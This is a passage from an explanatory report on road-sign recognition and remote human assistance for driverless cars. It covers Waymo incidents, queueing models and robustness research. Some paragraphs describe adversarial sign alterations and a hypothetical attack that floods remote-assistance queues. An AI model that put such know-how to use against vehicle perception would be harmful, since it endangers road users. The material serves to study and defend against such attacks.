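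Drivers can switch the whole system off, but it comes back on each time they start the car. The manual must explain that they remain responsible for obeying the actual limit, whatever the car displays.

The warnings reveal harmless errors better than dangerous ones. If the system reads an 80 sign as 30, it warns a driver who is doing 75, and the driver can see that the warning is wrong. If it reads a 30 sign as 80, it gives that driver no warning. The regulation doesn't require the car to display the limit unless the car is exceeding the limit the system has read, so in some cars the driver may see no sign of the error.

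### Error rates on British roads

Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports a test in which Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles on many kinds of road. The testers measured accuracy by distance, as the European rule does, and recorded whether each car displayed the correct limit whenever the limit changed.

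| Car | Correct by distance (%) | Correct when the limit changed (%) | Changes displayed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39 | 90.3 | about 1 in 10 |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98 | 82.6 | about 1 in 6 |
| MG ZS | 91.3 | 74.3 | about 1 in 4 |

All three exceeded 90 per cent by distance, although a British test does not repeat the official one. The two measures differ because the distance measure also counts the stretches where the limit stays the same. If the limit changes every five kilometres and a car displays the old limit for the first 500 metres each time, the car is right for 90 per cent of the distance despite being wrong at every change. It would pass on the distance measure alone, but should fail the two-second rule during approval.

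Dividing one error rate by the other gives a rough estimate of how long the mistakes lasted. If every mistake began at a change of limit, and the stretches between changes were similar in length, a mistake lasted about a third of a stretch in the MG, about a sixth in the BMW and about a ninth in the Tesla.

The Tesla had trouble with LED signs and in the countryside, where its map was less reliable. Its errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW made fewer but larger errors. The testers also saw readings of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, limits that they said do not exist in British law. A list of permitted limits would remove those readings. Thatcham warned that if such a reading feeds into adaptive cruise control, the car may brake or accelerate sharply.

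These error rates are far higher than the roughly half a per cent that the best programs achieved on the German benchmark, but a road system must also detect the sign, decide whether it applies to this lane and vehicle, and notice limits that begin without a number. The test covers only three cars, and Auto Express does not give the number of limit changes, so the differences between the models may be less certain than the decimal places suggest.

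Drivers have little reason to check a system that misreads one sign in 10,000, as the previous section explained, but they soon learn not to rely on one that is wrong at one speed-limit change in four. They may also stop paying attention to its warnings. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that this is why people turn the system off. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Thatcham considered the lowest score too low for most drivers to accept and trust the system.

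That is the judgement of people who test cars, not a measurement of what drivers do. The regulation does require manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance people drive with the system switched on, and how often they keep to or override the limit it has determined. From July 2024, national authorities had to pass combined figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years. These figures would not show how often drivers corrected the system's mistakes, because a driver who ignores a false limit of 30 and one who simply speeds are both counted as overriding the limit.

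Thatcham wants accuracy at limit changes to be part of official approval, and Al-Ani suggested a minimum of 90 per cent, which only the BMW would have met. Auto Express also reports that Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, will check speed-limit information on public roads for the first time.

### The Austin school bus

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, so the driver has to recognise a temporary signal on a vehicle and know the rule that goes with it.

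Waymo's difficulties with this signal drew official attention after an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, a driverless car stopped at a side street beside a bus, then drove round the front of the bus and along its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

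Waymo updated its software on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. The school district in Austin, Texas, then told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made the update. The district asked Waymo to suspend service when children were travelling to and from school, and the company refused. On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a formal software recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

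The incident of 12 January 2026 happened after the recall, at about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents and is separate from NHTSA, reconstructed the incident from video.

1. A westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes in each direction and no central barrier. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
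2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question of whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed the bus before the answer came.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

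Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and five of them were not operated by Waymo, so people evidently disregard the signal too.

The car was standing still and could have stayed there, so there was no time pressure from braking. It had already taken the correct action, and the agent's answer reversed it. This is the opposite of the usual argument for a human second reader, in which the person corrects the machine's misreading.

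The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan and so was not one of Waymo's overseas staff, but the NTSB does not mention a licence. A delay of a fraction of a second is also unlikely to explain the answer when both vehicles are stationary. The wording of the question put to the agent may matter more. It combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active, so a single "No" does not show which part the agent rejected. The NTSB has not published what the agent could see.

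The senator's office also used the case to dispute the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. The assurance is more credible when an agent proposes a path than when an agent answers a question about a signal. If a cyclist enters the proposed path, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the car can wait, as a car does in a video Waymo has published. But if the software requests help because its detection of an active signal is uncertain, it has no equally good observation with which to reject the agent's answer. It could still treat a "No" as insufficient when its own evidence points strongly to "Yes", as in the weighted combinations discussed earlier.

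The recall was meant to fix cars that slow or stop for a school bus and then continue. The January incident looked the same from the outside, but the car continued after a person answered its question incorrectly. New driving software would prevent a repeat only if it changed when the car requests help or how it uses the answer.

The NTSB lists a later incident, on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March, which the board added to its investigation. The station says the board is also reviewing cases in Austin in which Waymo vehicles drove past lowered railway-crossing arms.

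On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said all affected cars had the new software. The newspaper reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it.

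The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. So far, the January case is the only one of these incidents in which the published account describes a remote agent's answer as a step towards the violation.

Driverless taxis may also have had trouble with temporary road signs. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë*, an Albanian news report, describes a June 2026 recall of Waymo cars that could enter closed roadworks. It adds that California barred the company from the state's freeways in November. Both claims need confirmation from the regulators' documents.

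### The San Francisco blackout

The agent in Austin answered in time but gave the wrong answer. Three weeks earlier in San Francisco, answers came too late, although the cars already had a suitable rule for the situation.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power outage hit nearly a third of the city and left traffic signals dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. The software may also request confirmation from remote assistance before the car proceeds. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early years, and they had worked during smaller outages.

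Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The figure probably counts crossings, not separate signals, since many cars can pass the same one. Only some crossings led to a request, but those requests came close together and formed a backlog. Some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams.

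In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking one another. A blocked car may need another to move first, so answering requests in order of arrival can leave both stuck. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested that the mobile network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the agents' suggestions, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo confirmed that too many requests arrived at once, but its account does not rule out the other causes for individual cars.

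A small team of agents is workable only if different cars need help at different times, and the blackout broke that assumption. When one car meets a fallen branch, a car across the city is no more likely to meet one, but a power failure leads hundreds of cars to request help for the same reason within minutes. The resulting traffic jam can produce further requests. The queueing models in the next section show that staffing for an average day offers little protection against such a surge.

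A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe place while it waits meets the definition of Level 4. Smith argues that Level 3 might be a better label for a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, because that car depends on a person to resolve the situation.

Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the area. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. Afterwards it announced three changes:

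- Its cars would receive information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark signals more decisively.
- It would revise its confirmation checks to suit the current size of the fleet.
- It would improve its emergency plans with the city and update its training for emergency services.

The first change sends the whole fleet one piece of information instead of answering each car separately. Once a person or the electricity company's data has established that an area has no power, cars there don't each need confirmation that a dark signal is really dark. This should remove much of the backlog, but some junctions will still need a closer look. Police officers directed traffic at some of them that day, and the four-way-stop rule no longer applies where an officer is giving instructions. If cars request confirmation less often, their software has to recognise such exceptions on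 its own.

Waymo did not publish how many requests there were, how long the delays lasted, how many cars stalled, or how many confirmations changed what a car was about to do. The count of 7,000 crossings therefore shows that the cars often crossed without holding up traffic, but not how much the agents contributed.

### What operators disclose about remote assistants

More information about remote assistance workers became public after a Senate hearing in February 2026 touched on remote assistance. Aurora and six other companies described their operations in letters to Senator Markey, and some gave his office further figures. The table combines the letters with those figures. Signal delay is the time a message takes to travel in one direction, excluding the time a person takes to answer.

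| Company | Where the agents work | Signal delay (milliseconds) | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | median 150 in the US, 250 abroad | 9 hours |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | not given | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Zoox | several centres in the US | worst case 333 | not given |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh | not given | 12 hours |
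| May Mobility | Ann Arbor (Michigan) | 100–140, worst case 500 | 7.75 hours |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 to the agent, 80 back | not given |
| Nuro | centres in the US | 200 | not given |

Most of the companies say their agents can only advise. Tesla's agents can also drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training.

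Only Waymo indicated the full time from request to answer, and its phrase "a matter of seconds" could mean three seconds or thirty. It is also an average, so a day like the one in San Francisco would not show up in it. The companies gave more information about signal delay, which is easier to measure.

In its letter, Waymo treats the ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, although it gives both numbers. With 70 agents on duty and 3,000 vehicles, there are roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The number of cars driving per agent is lower, since some are always charging or parked. But Waymo certifies each agent for particular tasks, so not every agent can answer every request.

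The company's weekly totals give an upper limit on the average amount of human help per trip. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 106 seconds for each of the 400,000 paid trips if no agent is ever idle. The actual average must be lower because agents spend some time waiting for requests, and it includes tasks such as checking whether a car is clean. Agents therefore cannot supervise every trip constantly, but they have enough time to answer one or two short questions per trip.

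Zoox gave the most specific account of what it does when its agents receive more requests than they can handle. It monitors how busy they are and can bring in more agents, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis matters most in a blackout, since extra agents take time to arrive. But it works best before the cars are stuck, because a car that has already stopped in a junction still needs help.

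All seven companies declined to say how often agents intervene. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent in 2026. By then, better software for changing lanes and avoiding obstacles handled many of these cases. Without the total number of interactions, these shares do not show how far the need for human help has fallen.

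### Prevented errors leave no public trace

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a system can fail in a particular way. In the Austin case, a car stopped correctly and sent a remote agent a sensible question, but then broke the law because of the agent's answer. Estimating how much remote agents help or harm overall also requires records of the cases in which nothing went wrong.

| Car's own reading | Agent's answer | Result | Likely public record |
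|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The agent prevents an error | None |
| Right | Right | The car loses a little time | None, unless it blocks traffic |
| Right | Wrong | The agent causes an error | A report, if someone notices |
| Wrong | Wrong | The error remains | A report, if someone notices |

Publicly recorded incidents can mislead readers about whether human agents reduce errors. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that cars ask agents 10,000 questions about school buses and always follow the answer, and that agents are wrong 1 per cent of the time whether or not the car's own reading is correct. The agents' 100 wrong answers would cut errors by four-fifths if the cars alone would have been wrong 500 times, but double them if the cars alone would have been wrong only 50 times. In both cases, the public record would show the same 100 incidents, each with a wrong answer from a person.

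Comparing Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers is just as difficult. The cars drive more than four million miles a week, but the company has not published how many stopped school buses they meet, so the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta could be a high or a low rate. Several other vehicles also passed the bus on the morning of 12 January, but counts of driverless-car incidents do not include them.

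The companies probably hold much of the missing information. Waymo logs every interaction and assesses its agents on correctness and speed. Tesla audits random samples of help requests. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with each request, and the agent can approve or replace it, so Motional should be able to tell from its logs how often agents replaced the car's plan. Reviewers would have to replay the scene and judge both plans to find out whether the agent's was better.

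Senator Edward J. Markey's letter asked, among other things, what proportion of remote assistance sessions led to human input that altered the vehicle's driving plan. None of the companies gave a figure, and Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential. His office has since announced legislation that would set standards for agents' location, qualifications and signal delay, and require companies to report on remote assistance.

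## Models of how many requests a human team can answer

Without published request rates, some researchers have assumed a rate and calculated how many human agents a driverless fleet would need. Others have assumed a fixed number of agents and worked out which requests should reach them.

### How waiting grows near full load

The wait for a free agent depends on how many requests arrive, how long each one takes and how many agents are on duty. In an invented example, a fleet sends 500 requests an hour to six agents, and each request takes 30 seconds. Each agent can answer 120 requests an hour and the team can answer 720, so the agents are busy 69 per cent of the time. Some requests still wait because they arrive at random. About four arrive in an average half minute, but sometimes eight do, which is more than six agents can handle at once.

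Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, calculates the chance of waiting with the Erlang C formula, which many call centres use to decide how many staff they need. Let m be the number of agents, and let a be the request rate divided by the rate at which one agent can answer. Then

A = (a^m / m!) × m / (m − a)

chance of waiting = A / [1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m−1)/(m−1)! + A]

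mean wait = chance of waiting / (team's capacity − request rate)

In the example, a is 4.17 and m is 6. About a third of requests wait, for 16 seconds on average, and the mean wait over all requests is about 5 seconds. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, that any agent can answer any request, and that no car withdraws its request. The table shows the results when the same six agents receive more or fewer requests.

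| Requests per hour | Time agents are busy (%) | Requests that wait (%) | Mean wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 42 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 69 | 33 | 5 |
| 600 | 83 | 59 | 18 |
| 650 | 90 | 75 | 38 |
| 700 | 97 | 92 | 166 |

Going from 500 to 700 requests an hour adds 40 per cent to the work but makes the wait about 30 times as long. The team can clear a queue that forms by chance only with its spare capacity, which falls from 220 requests an hour to 20.

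Slower answers have the same effect. *FleetAgent* (2026), which proposes an assistant for remote operators, points out that an operator who switches vehicles must first work out what is happening around the new one. If this added ten seconds to each of the 500 requests, the mean wait would rise from 5 to 72 seconds.

A moving car can't wait even the 30 seconds of handling time, so the queue matters mainly to cars that have stopped or can stop.

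### When one cause makes every car ask

If requests in the example rise tenfold, to 5,000 an hour, the team can still answer only 720, so the backlog grows by about 4,280 an hour. After ten minutes, a new request would wait about an hour. If the surge ended after one hour and requests fell back to 500, the team would need more than 19 hours to clear the backlog with its spare capacity.

The fleet would average about 690 requests an hour over a full day that included this hour. This is below the team's capacity of 720, so a manager who looked only at daily averages would conclude that six agents were enough.

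With ten times as many cars and 60 agents, only about 0.5 per cent of requests would wait on an ordinary day, compared with a third in the small fleet, because chance variations largely cancel out in a big team. The bigger fleet loses that advantage in an event like the San Francisco blackout, when having more cars just means more requests at once.

An attacker could also cause such a surge by altering signs. The changes would only need to lower the software's confidence enough to trigger a request, not make it misread the sign. If 50 altered signs stood on busy roads and 100 cars from the fleet passed each one every hour, they would produce the 5,000 requests. A car with an emergency elsewhere would have to wait in the same queue.

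### Staffing models for driverless fleets

Goodall estimated how many remote operators the United States would need if every car drove itself. He assumed that 25.3 million vehicles would be on the road in the busiest hour of the day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift. He also assumed that each vehicle would need help once every 397 hours, a figure he derived from Waymo's 2018 reports of how often its test cars left automated mode. He required enough operators that the chance of a car needing help when none was free would be no higher than the chance of an airline pilot falling ill on duty, about 1 in 4 million per hour.

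The country would need 4,074 operators for one-minute requests and 37,538 for ten-minute requests, counting two 12-hour shifts and days off. The safety target made little difference. For five-minute requests, tightening it from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion added only 6.3 per cent to the staff, because random variation is small in a system of this size.

Goodall also tested a sudden evacuation that put a million extra cars on the road. In the busiest hour of the night shift, 57 per cent of requests would have to wait. He gives 8 seconds as the average wait for queued cars, but his formula produces the average for all requests. Queued cars would wait about 14 seconds. These waits are short for an evacuation because the model assumes that every car sends requests at its usual rate, so a million extra cars add less than 6 per cent to the load. If each extra car sent one request within the hour,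 they would send more than twenty times as many requests as the night shift could answer at five minutes each.

The assumed request rate is also doubtful. Goodall estimated it from how often test cars returned to manual driving. He acknowledges that this is not the same as a request for help and that he used it for lack of a better measure. For five-minute requests, his method would give a fleet of 3,000 cars about six operators at a time, while Waymo had about 70 on duty for a fleet of that size. Waymo's agents also do other work, but the gap suggests that requests are more frequent than he assumed.

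In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied requests that arrive in batches. In the system they envisioned, a car that predicts difficulty ahead reports its situation to a centre, where software simulates many ways the next moments could unfold. A different person answers each simulated scene, and the car receives the answers before it reaches the difficulty. One request can therefore create hundreds of tasks at once.

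Daw and colleagues assumed one minute per task and chose enough operators to keep the chance that all of them were busy at 1 in 1,000. A fleet of 1,000 taxis then needed no more operators than cars, even when tasks came in batches of 500, and larger fleets needed fewer operators per car. They conclude that remote teams need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car would.

In the model, the number of operators grows more slowly than the number of requests. Drivers in the New York area cover three times as many miles a year as those in Phoenix, but the model gives New York only 2.5 times as many operators. This leaves little spare capacity, because New York's operators would be busy 87 per cent of the time in the peak hour, and a 15 per cent rise in requests would be more than they could handle.

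Batch size has a larger effect, since doubling it doubles the staff needed. Suppose 1,000 one-minute tasks arrive each minute. If they arrive one at a time, about 1,100 operators are enough to meet the 1-in-1,000 target. If they arrive in ten batches of 100, Daw and colleagues' rough approximation gives about 1,700. They show that a planner who treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will always hire too few people.

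The batches come from simulated scenes, but a hundred cars reaching traffic lights that are out in the same minute would load a team in much the same way. The company would then need enough staff for the largest number of cars that one cause can affect at once, which is far harder to predict than an average.

### Deferral when the reviewers are busy

A company can't hire enough people to handle every surge in requests, so it needs a rule for which cases to send to a person. The basic deferral rule compares the machine's expected error with the person's expected error plus a fixed penalty for asking. When requests wait in a queue, the penalty varies because each new request delays the ones behind it.

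Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, worked out a rule for this situation. Their example is a social network where software decides whether posts stay up and people review some of them. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023. Platforms commonly send a post to a reviewer when its estimated harm lies between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed thresholds send too many posts at busy times and too few at quiet ones, and that they ignore how uncertain each kind of post is. Their own rule sends a post to a reviewer if

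w × r × l > Q

where r is the expected harm per hour if the software decides alone, l is how many hours the post will stay in view, Q is the number of similar posts already waiting, and w is a weight that the designer sets. When a reviewer becomes free, he or she takes a post from the group with the longest queue, after an adjustment for how quickly people can review that kind of post.

For a sign reader, the left side might be 8 for a doubtful stop sign and 0.5 for a doubtful parking sign. The car would request help with both signs if no requests were waiting, with only the stop sign if three were waiting, and with neither if ten were waiting.

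Lykouris and Weng measure each policy's extra loss compared with an ideal policy that uses the available reviewers as well as possible. If the software decides everything, or people review everything, the extra loss grows at least in proportion to the longest time a post stays in view. Under their rule it grows only with the square root of that time, so if posts stay up 100 times as long, the extra loss rises about tenfold instead of a hundredfold. They prove that no deterministic rule can achieve slower growth. In their simulations, the rule also did much better than rules that ignored the queue.

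On the road, the same rule would cut cars off from help just when something unusual had happened to many of them. That is acceptable only if the cars can act safely by themselves. The model also assumes that reviewers always find the right answer, which was not true in the Austin school bus case.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) criticises the ideal policy in this comparison for assuming that a person reviews every accepted case immediately. It proposes a benchmark that is subject to the same queue as the real system and is penalised for both reviewing and waiting. This matters for safety claims because a rule can score close to an ideal that ignores delays and still leave cars waiting.

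Much other research limits each person's workload instead of modelling a queue. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns who is good at which cases while keeping everyone within a long-run limit. This limit protects people from too much work over a month, but on its own it would not prevent a twenty-minute overload.

Workload can affect accuracy as well as speed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) gives the deferral rule two inputs, the current image and the amount of work the person has already done, and keeps the person's total workload between a lower and an upper bound. The rule can then send fewer cases to someone whose accuracy is falling. A rule for remote assistants would need to fit their own pattern of fatigue. Aurora, whose agents work 12-hour shifts, relies on breaks away from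 the desk, fatigue training and time off for people who report being tired.

### Errors that a stricter rule for asking leaves unseen

The easiest way to shorten a queue is to have cars ask only when they are very unsure. In an invented example, a fleet reads 100,000 signs an hour and its confidence is well calibrated.

| Confidence | Readings per hour | Wrong readings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 200 | 100 |
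| 0.60 to 0.90 | 300 | 60 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 4,500 | 135 |
| Above 0.99 | 95,000 | 95 |

If cars send a request whenever their confidence is below 0.90, they send 500 an hour, and people see 160 of the 390 wrong readings. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 reduces the requests to 200 an hour but raises the number of unseen errors from 230 to 290. With a threshold of 0.99, people would see 295 errors, but there would be 5,000 requests an hour, which would require at least 42 agents. The 95 most confident errors would still go unseen, and a sign altered to produce a confidence of 0.999, as in the earlier attack example, would add to them.

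A stricter rule also slows learning. Lykouris and Weng point out that the software gets correct labels only for the cases people review, so an error in an unreviewed group can persist indefinitely. They reserve a place in the queue for cases whose labels would improve later decisions, but let only one such case wait at a time. A fleet could similarly send confident readings for review whenever an agent is free.

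People who monitor automated cars can step in without waiting for a request. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) tested 24 people who monitored videos from three to nine simulated automated cars and decided which ones needed a human operator. Participants arranged help 92 per cent of the time when a car requested it, and left the car alone 94 per cent of the time when it didn't. Most of the cars that made no request needed no help, so the 94 per cent isn't an error rate, but the results suggest that monitors largely follow the car's own assessment. They may therefore miss a sign that a car has confidently misread, because the car won't request help.

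### What each remedy for overload costs

A safe default action, such as stopping at a doubtful stop sign, doesn't change the length of the queue but makes waiting less dangerous. However, a stopped car can itself be a hazard. In many of the incidents discussed in *When Stopping Fails* (2026), emergency crews had to contact remote assistance or switch off the self-driving system by hand. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey adds that a plan to pull over when no answer comes assumes that the car can get off the road without guidance.

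Stopped cars can also create more work for operators. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, the longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to call an operator, whether or not it needed one (r = 0.83). More than half of the needless calls were for cars picking up or dropping off passengers. An amber border that appeared after ten seconds, to show that the car had detected that it was stopped, reduced needless calls but also prevented some useful ones. The researchers removed the border only from events at the end of a trial, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference.

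With a time limit, a car that gets no answer in time withdraws its request and takes its default action. If each car in the tenfold surge did this after 20 seconds, no car would wait longer than that, and no agent would answer about a scene that had since changed. But at least 86 per cent of the cars would get no answer, so the safety of the time limit depends on the default action.

Ranking requests by risk protects the cars with the most urgent ones. If 500 of the 5,000 requests were urgent and agents always took those first, an urgent request would wait about 16 seconds on average. Agents could then answer only 220 of the other 4,500, or fewer than one in twenty, so an urgent request that the software ranked too low would almost certainly go unanswered. *FleetAgent* calculates an urgency score from compact messages that each vehicle sends about its plans, and gives the operator a short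 explanation. If the vehicle has misread the sign, the score may be based on the same mistake.

Sharing one answer among all cars at the same sign removes far more work than the other remedies. If the 5,000 requests came from 50 signs, people would answer only 50 questions. However, a wrong answer would then reach every car at that sign. With an error rate of 1 per cent, separate answers would mislead about 50 cars scattered across the city. Shared answers would mislead the same number on average, but they would usually mislead none and occasionally 100 cars at one junction. Shared answers also have to expire quickly, because a police officer may arrive or a crew may repair the signal.

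The time saved could be used for a second review. People tend to fail on the same images, so a second reviewer would not catch every mistake. If two people were each wrong in 1 per cent of cases, with the error consistency of 0.331 that Geirhos and colleagues measured between two people on unusual images, both would be wrong in about 1 case in 300. If their mistakes were unrelated, it would be 1 in 10,000. The shared error rate is still about a third of a single reviewer's, and the car can take the cautious action when the two disagree. For separate requests, a second opinion adds delay. In the ordinary hour with six agents, double-checking a fifth of the 500 requests would raise the work to 600 answers and the mean wait from 5 to roughly 18 seconds. The car would also have to wait for the slower of the two reviewers. This delay is acceptable for a stopped car waiting to pass a school bus,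 but not for one blocking a junction.

Reviewing events afterward adds nothing to the queue if people other than the agents do it, but its value depends on which events the reviewers see. Aurora records a session from the moment an agent opens the assistance software, and reviews such recordings to improve its product. These recordings leave out trucks that sent no request, so reviewers would still need the random sample of confident readings suggested earlier.

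## Engineering tests of designs that need no human answer during the drive

A design that needs no human answer during the drive avoids queues and late answers. People can still contribute beforehand, by choosing signs that both people and machines read well or by supplying judgements to train a network. Engineers can also replace a person's second opinion with other evidence, such as old photographs of the sign, another camera or another model. This evidence helps only if it tends to be right when the classifier is wrong.

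### Signs redrawn for machines and people

Most defences against attacks change the classifier. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, changed the signs as well. For seven warning and prohibitory signs, such as "slippery road" and "no overtaking", they searched for pictograms and colours that a network could still classify correctly under attack. They kept the outer shapes because a triangle or a circle has its own meaning.

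They looked for the sign design and the network f that together minimise the average of

max over δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)

where x is an image of a sign in that design, y is its true class and δ is the most damaging change the attacker can make. Adversarial training, which teaches a network with attacked images and their correct labels, solves the same problem for a fixed sign design.

For each sign, the researchers found five alternative pictograms online, trained networks on each alternative and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy under attack. They then gave the pictograms random colours. In each round, they trained the network briefly, attacked images of one sign and changed that sign's colour slightly to reduce the loss.

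This produced two sets of signs, one designed to resist stickers covering about 5 per cent of the image and the other to resist faint changes to the whole image file. The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of images that a network classifies correctly while under attack. All the networks had adversarial training.

| Attack | Network | Standard signs | Redesigned signs |
|---|---|---|---|
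| Stickers | ResNet-18 | 67.53 | 83.86 |
| Stickers | MobileNet | 45.28 | 69.86 |
| Faint changes | ResNet-18 | 49.25 | 74.43 |
| Faint changes | MobileNet | 28.09 | 60.58 |

The sticker results matter more for roads. The redesign raised accuracy on signs with stickers by 16 percentage points for one network and 25 for the other, and slightly raised accuracy on signs without stickers. The attacker knew the network's weights and optimised the stickers against the new signs, so the gain does not depend on using stickers designed for the old ones. Still, ResNet-18 misread about one attacked image in six. The tests used only digital images of signs and stickers, and Shua and colleagues say the method is not ready for use on roads.

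They also tested the signs on 108 people, who each saw a legend and then classified 14 images as one of the seven signs. Mean accuracy was 0.94 for the standard signs, 0.93 for the signs designed to resist stickers and 0.90 for those designed to resist faint changes. Only the drop to 0.90 was statistically significant. The results are encouraging for the sticker-resistant set, but a driver gets no legend and has less time. The researchers leave colour-blind readers to future work, which is a serious gap because most of the benefit came from colour.

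Shua and colleagues mention economic and policy obstacles but give no cost. As an illustration, replacing 500,000 of these signs early in one country, at 200 euros each, would cost 100 million euros. Installing the new design only when a sign wears out would cost little extra, but both designs would remain on the road for years, and an attacker could target the old ones.

Another drawback is that cars already on the road might read the new signs worse than the old ones if their owners never update the software, even with no attacker involved. In the comparison of Austrian and German signs, networks lost 15 to 23 percentage points on a design they had not trained on.

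### Teaching a network to rely on shape

Changing the training leaves the signs as they are. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that imitate how human sight develops between birth and the age of 25. In their main version, each pass through the training images stands for two months of life. Early images are blurred and almost colourless, and the software removes their weakest patterns to imitate poor sensitivity to contrast. The colour at a given age is

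image = (1 − s) × grey version + s × colour version

where s rises from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult. All tests use normal, sharp images.

The researchers measured shape bias with the cue-conflict images described earlier, which combine one object's shape with another's texture. Adults choose the shape about 96 per cent of the time. After training on 1.5 million ordinary images, a standard network chose it 34 per cent of the time. The main developmental version chose it 83 per cent of the time but was 4.3 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. A milder version reached 70 per cent and was slightly more accurate than the standard network. Contrast had the largest effect, although earlier work had concentrated on blur.

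The developmental network also did better under blur, noise and simulated weather. Against projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the network's error, accuracy at the highest strength rose from 11 to only 39 per cent. The attack used the network's own weights, so part of the gain remained even when the attack was aimed at that network.

Testing a network with only one type of attack can make it seem safer than it is. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, used AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, including some that don't need the network's weights. They left out seven models that imitate an early stage of the brain's visual system because the attack software could not run on them properly, and they suspect that earlier tests overestimated how robust these models were. This problem is less likely for Lu and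 colleagues, who changed only the training images and added no component that would obstruct an attack, but a test with AutoAttack would be stronger evidence.

Hoak and colleagues compared 118 models on 106 tests, many of which measure similarity to human behaviour or to activity in the visual brain. Average similarity to brain activity explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in the models' accuracy under attack. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7 per cent under the weakest attack and was not significantly related to accuracy under stronger ones. Tests of whether a model prefers shape to texture predicted accuracy under attack much better. This supports training for shape over training for general human likeness, though a correlation across existing models doesn't prove that shape training causes robustness.

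The direct evidence for traffic signs is weak. In a ten-week student project, *Adversary ML Resilience in Autonomous Driving through Human Centered Perception Mechanisms*, Shah (2023) trained networks on 520 pictures of octagons, circles and other shapes, then tested them on road signs altered with tape, graffiti or light. The best shape-trained network scored 0.41 on a combined measure of accuracy, speed and generalisation, compared with 0.65 for a network with ordinary adversarial training on signs.

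Shape can distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign, but not a 30 sign from an 80 sign unless the network also learns the shapes of the digits. Relying on the outline could also make false signs more effective, because the detector Ma and colleagues tested already depended more on the octagon than on the word "stop".

### Labels that record disagreement and similarity

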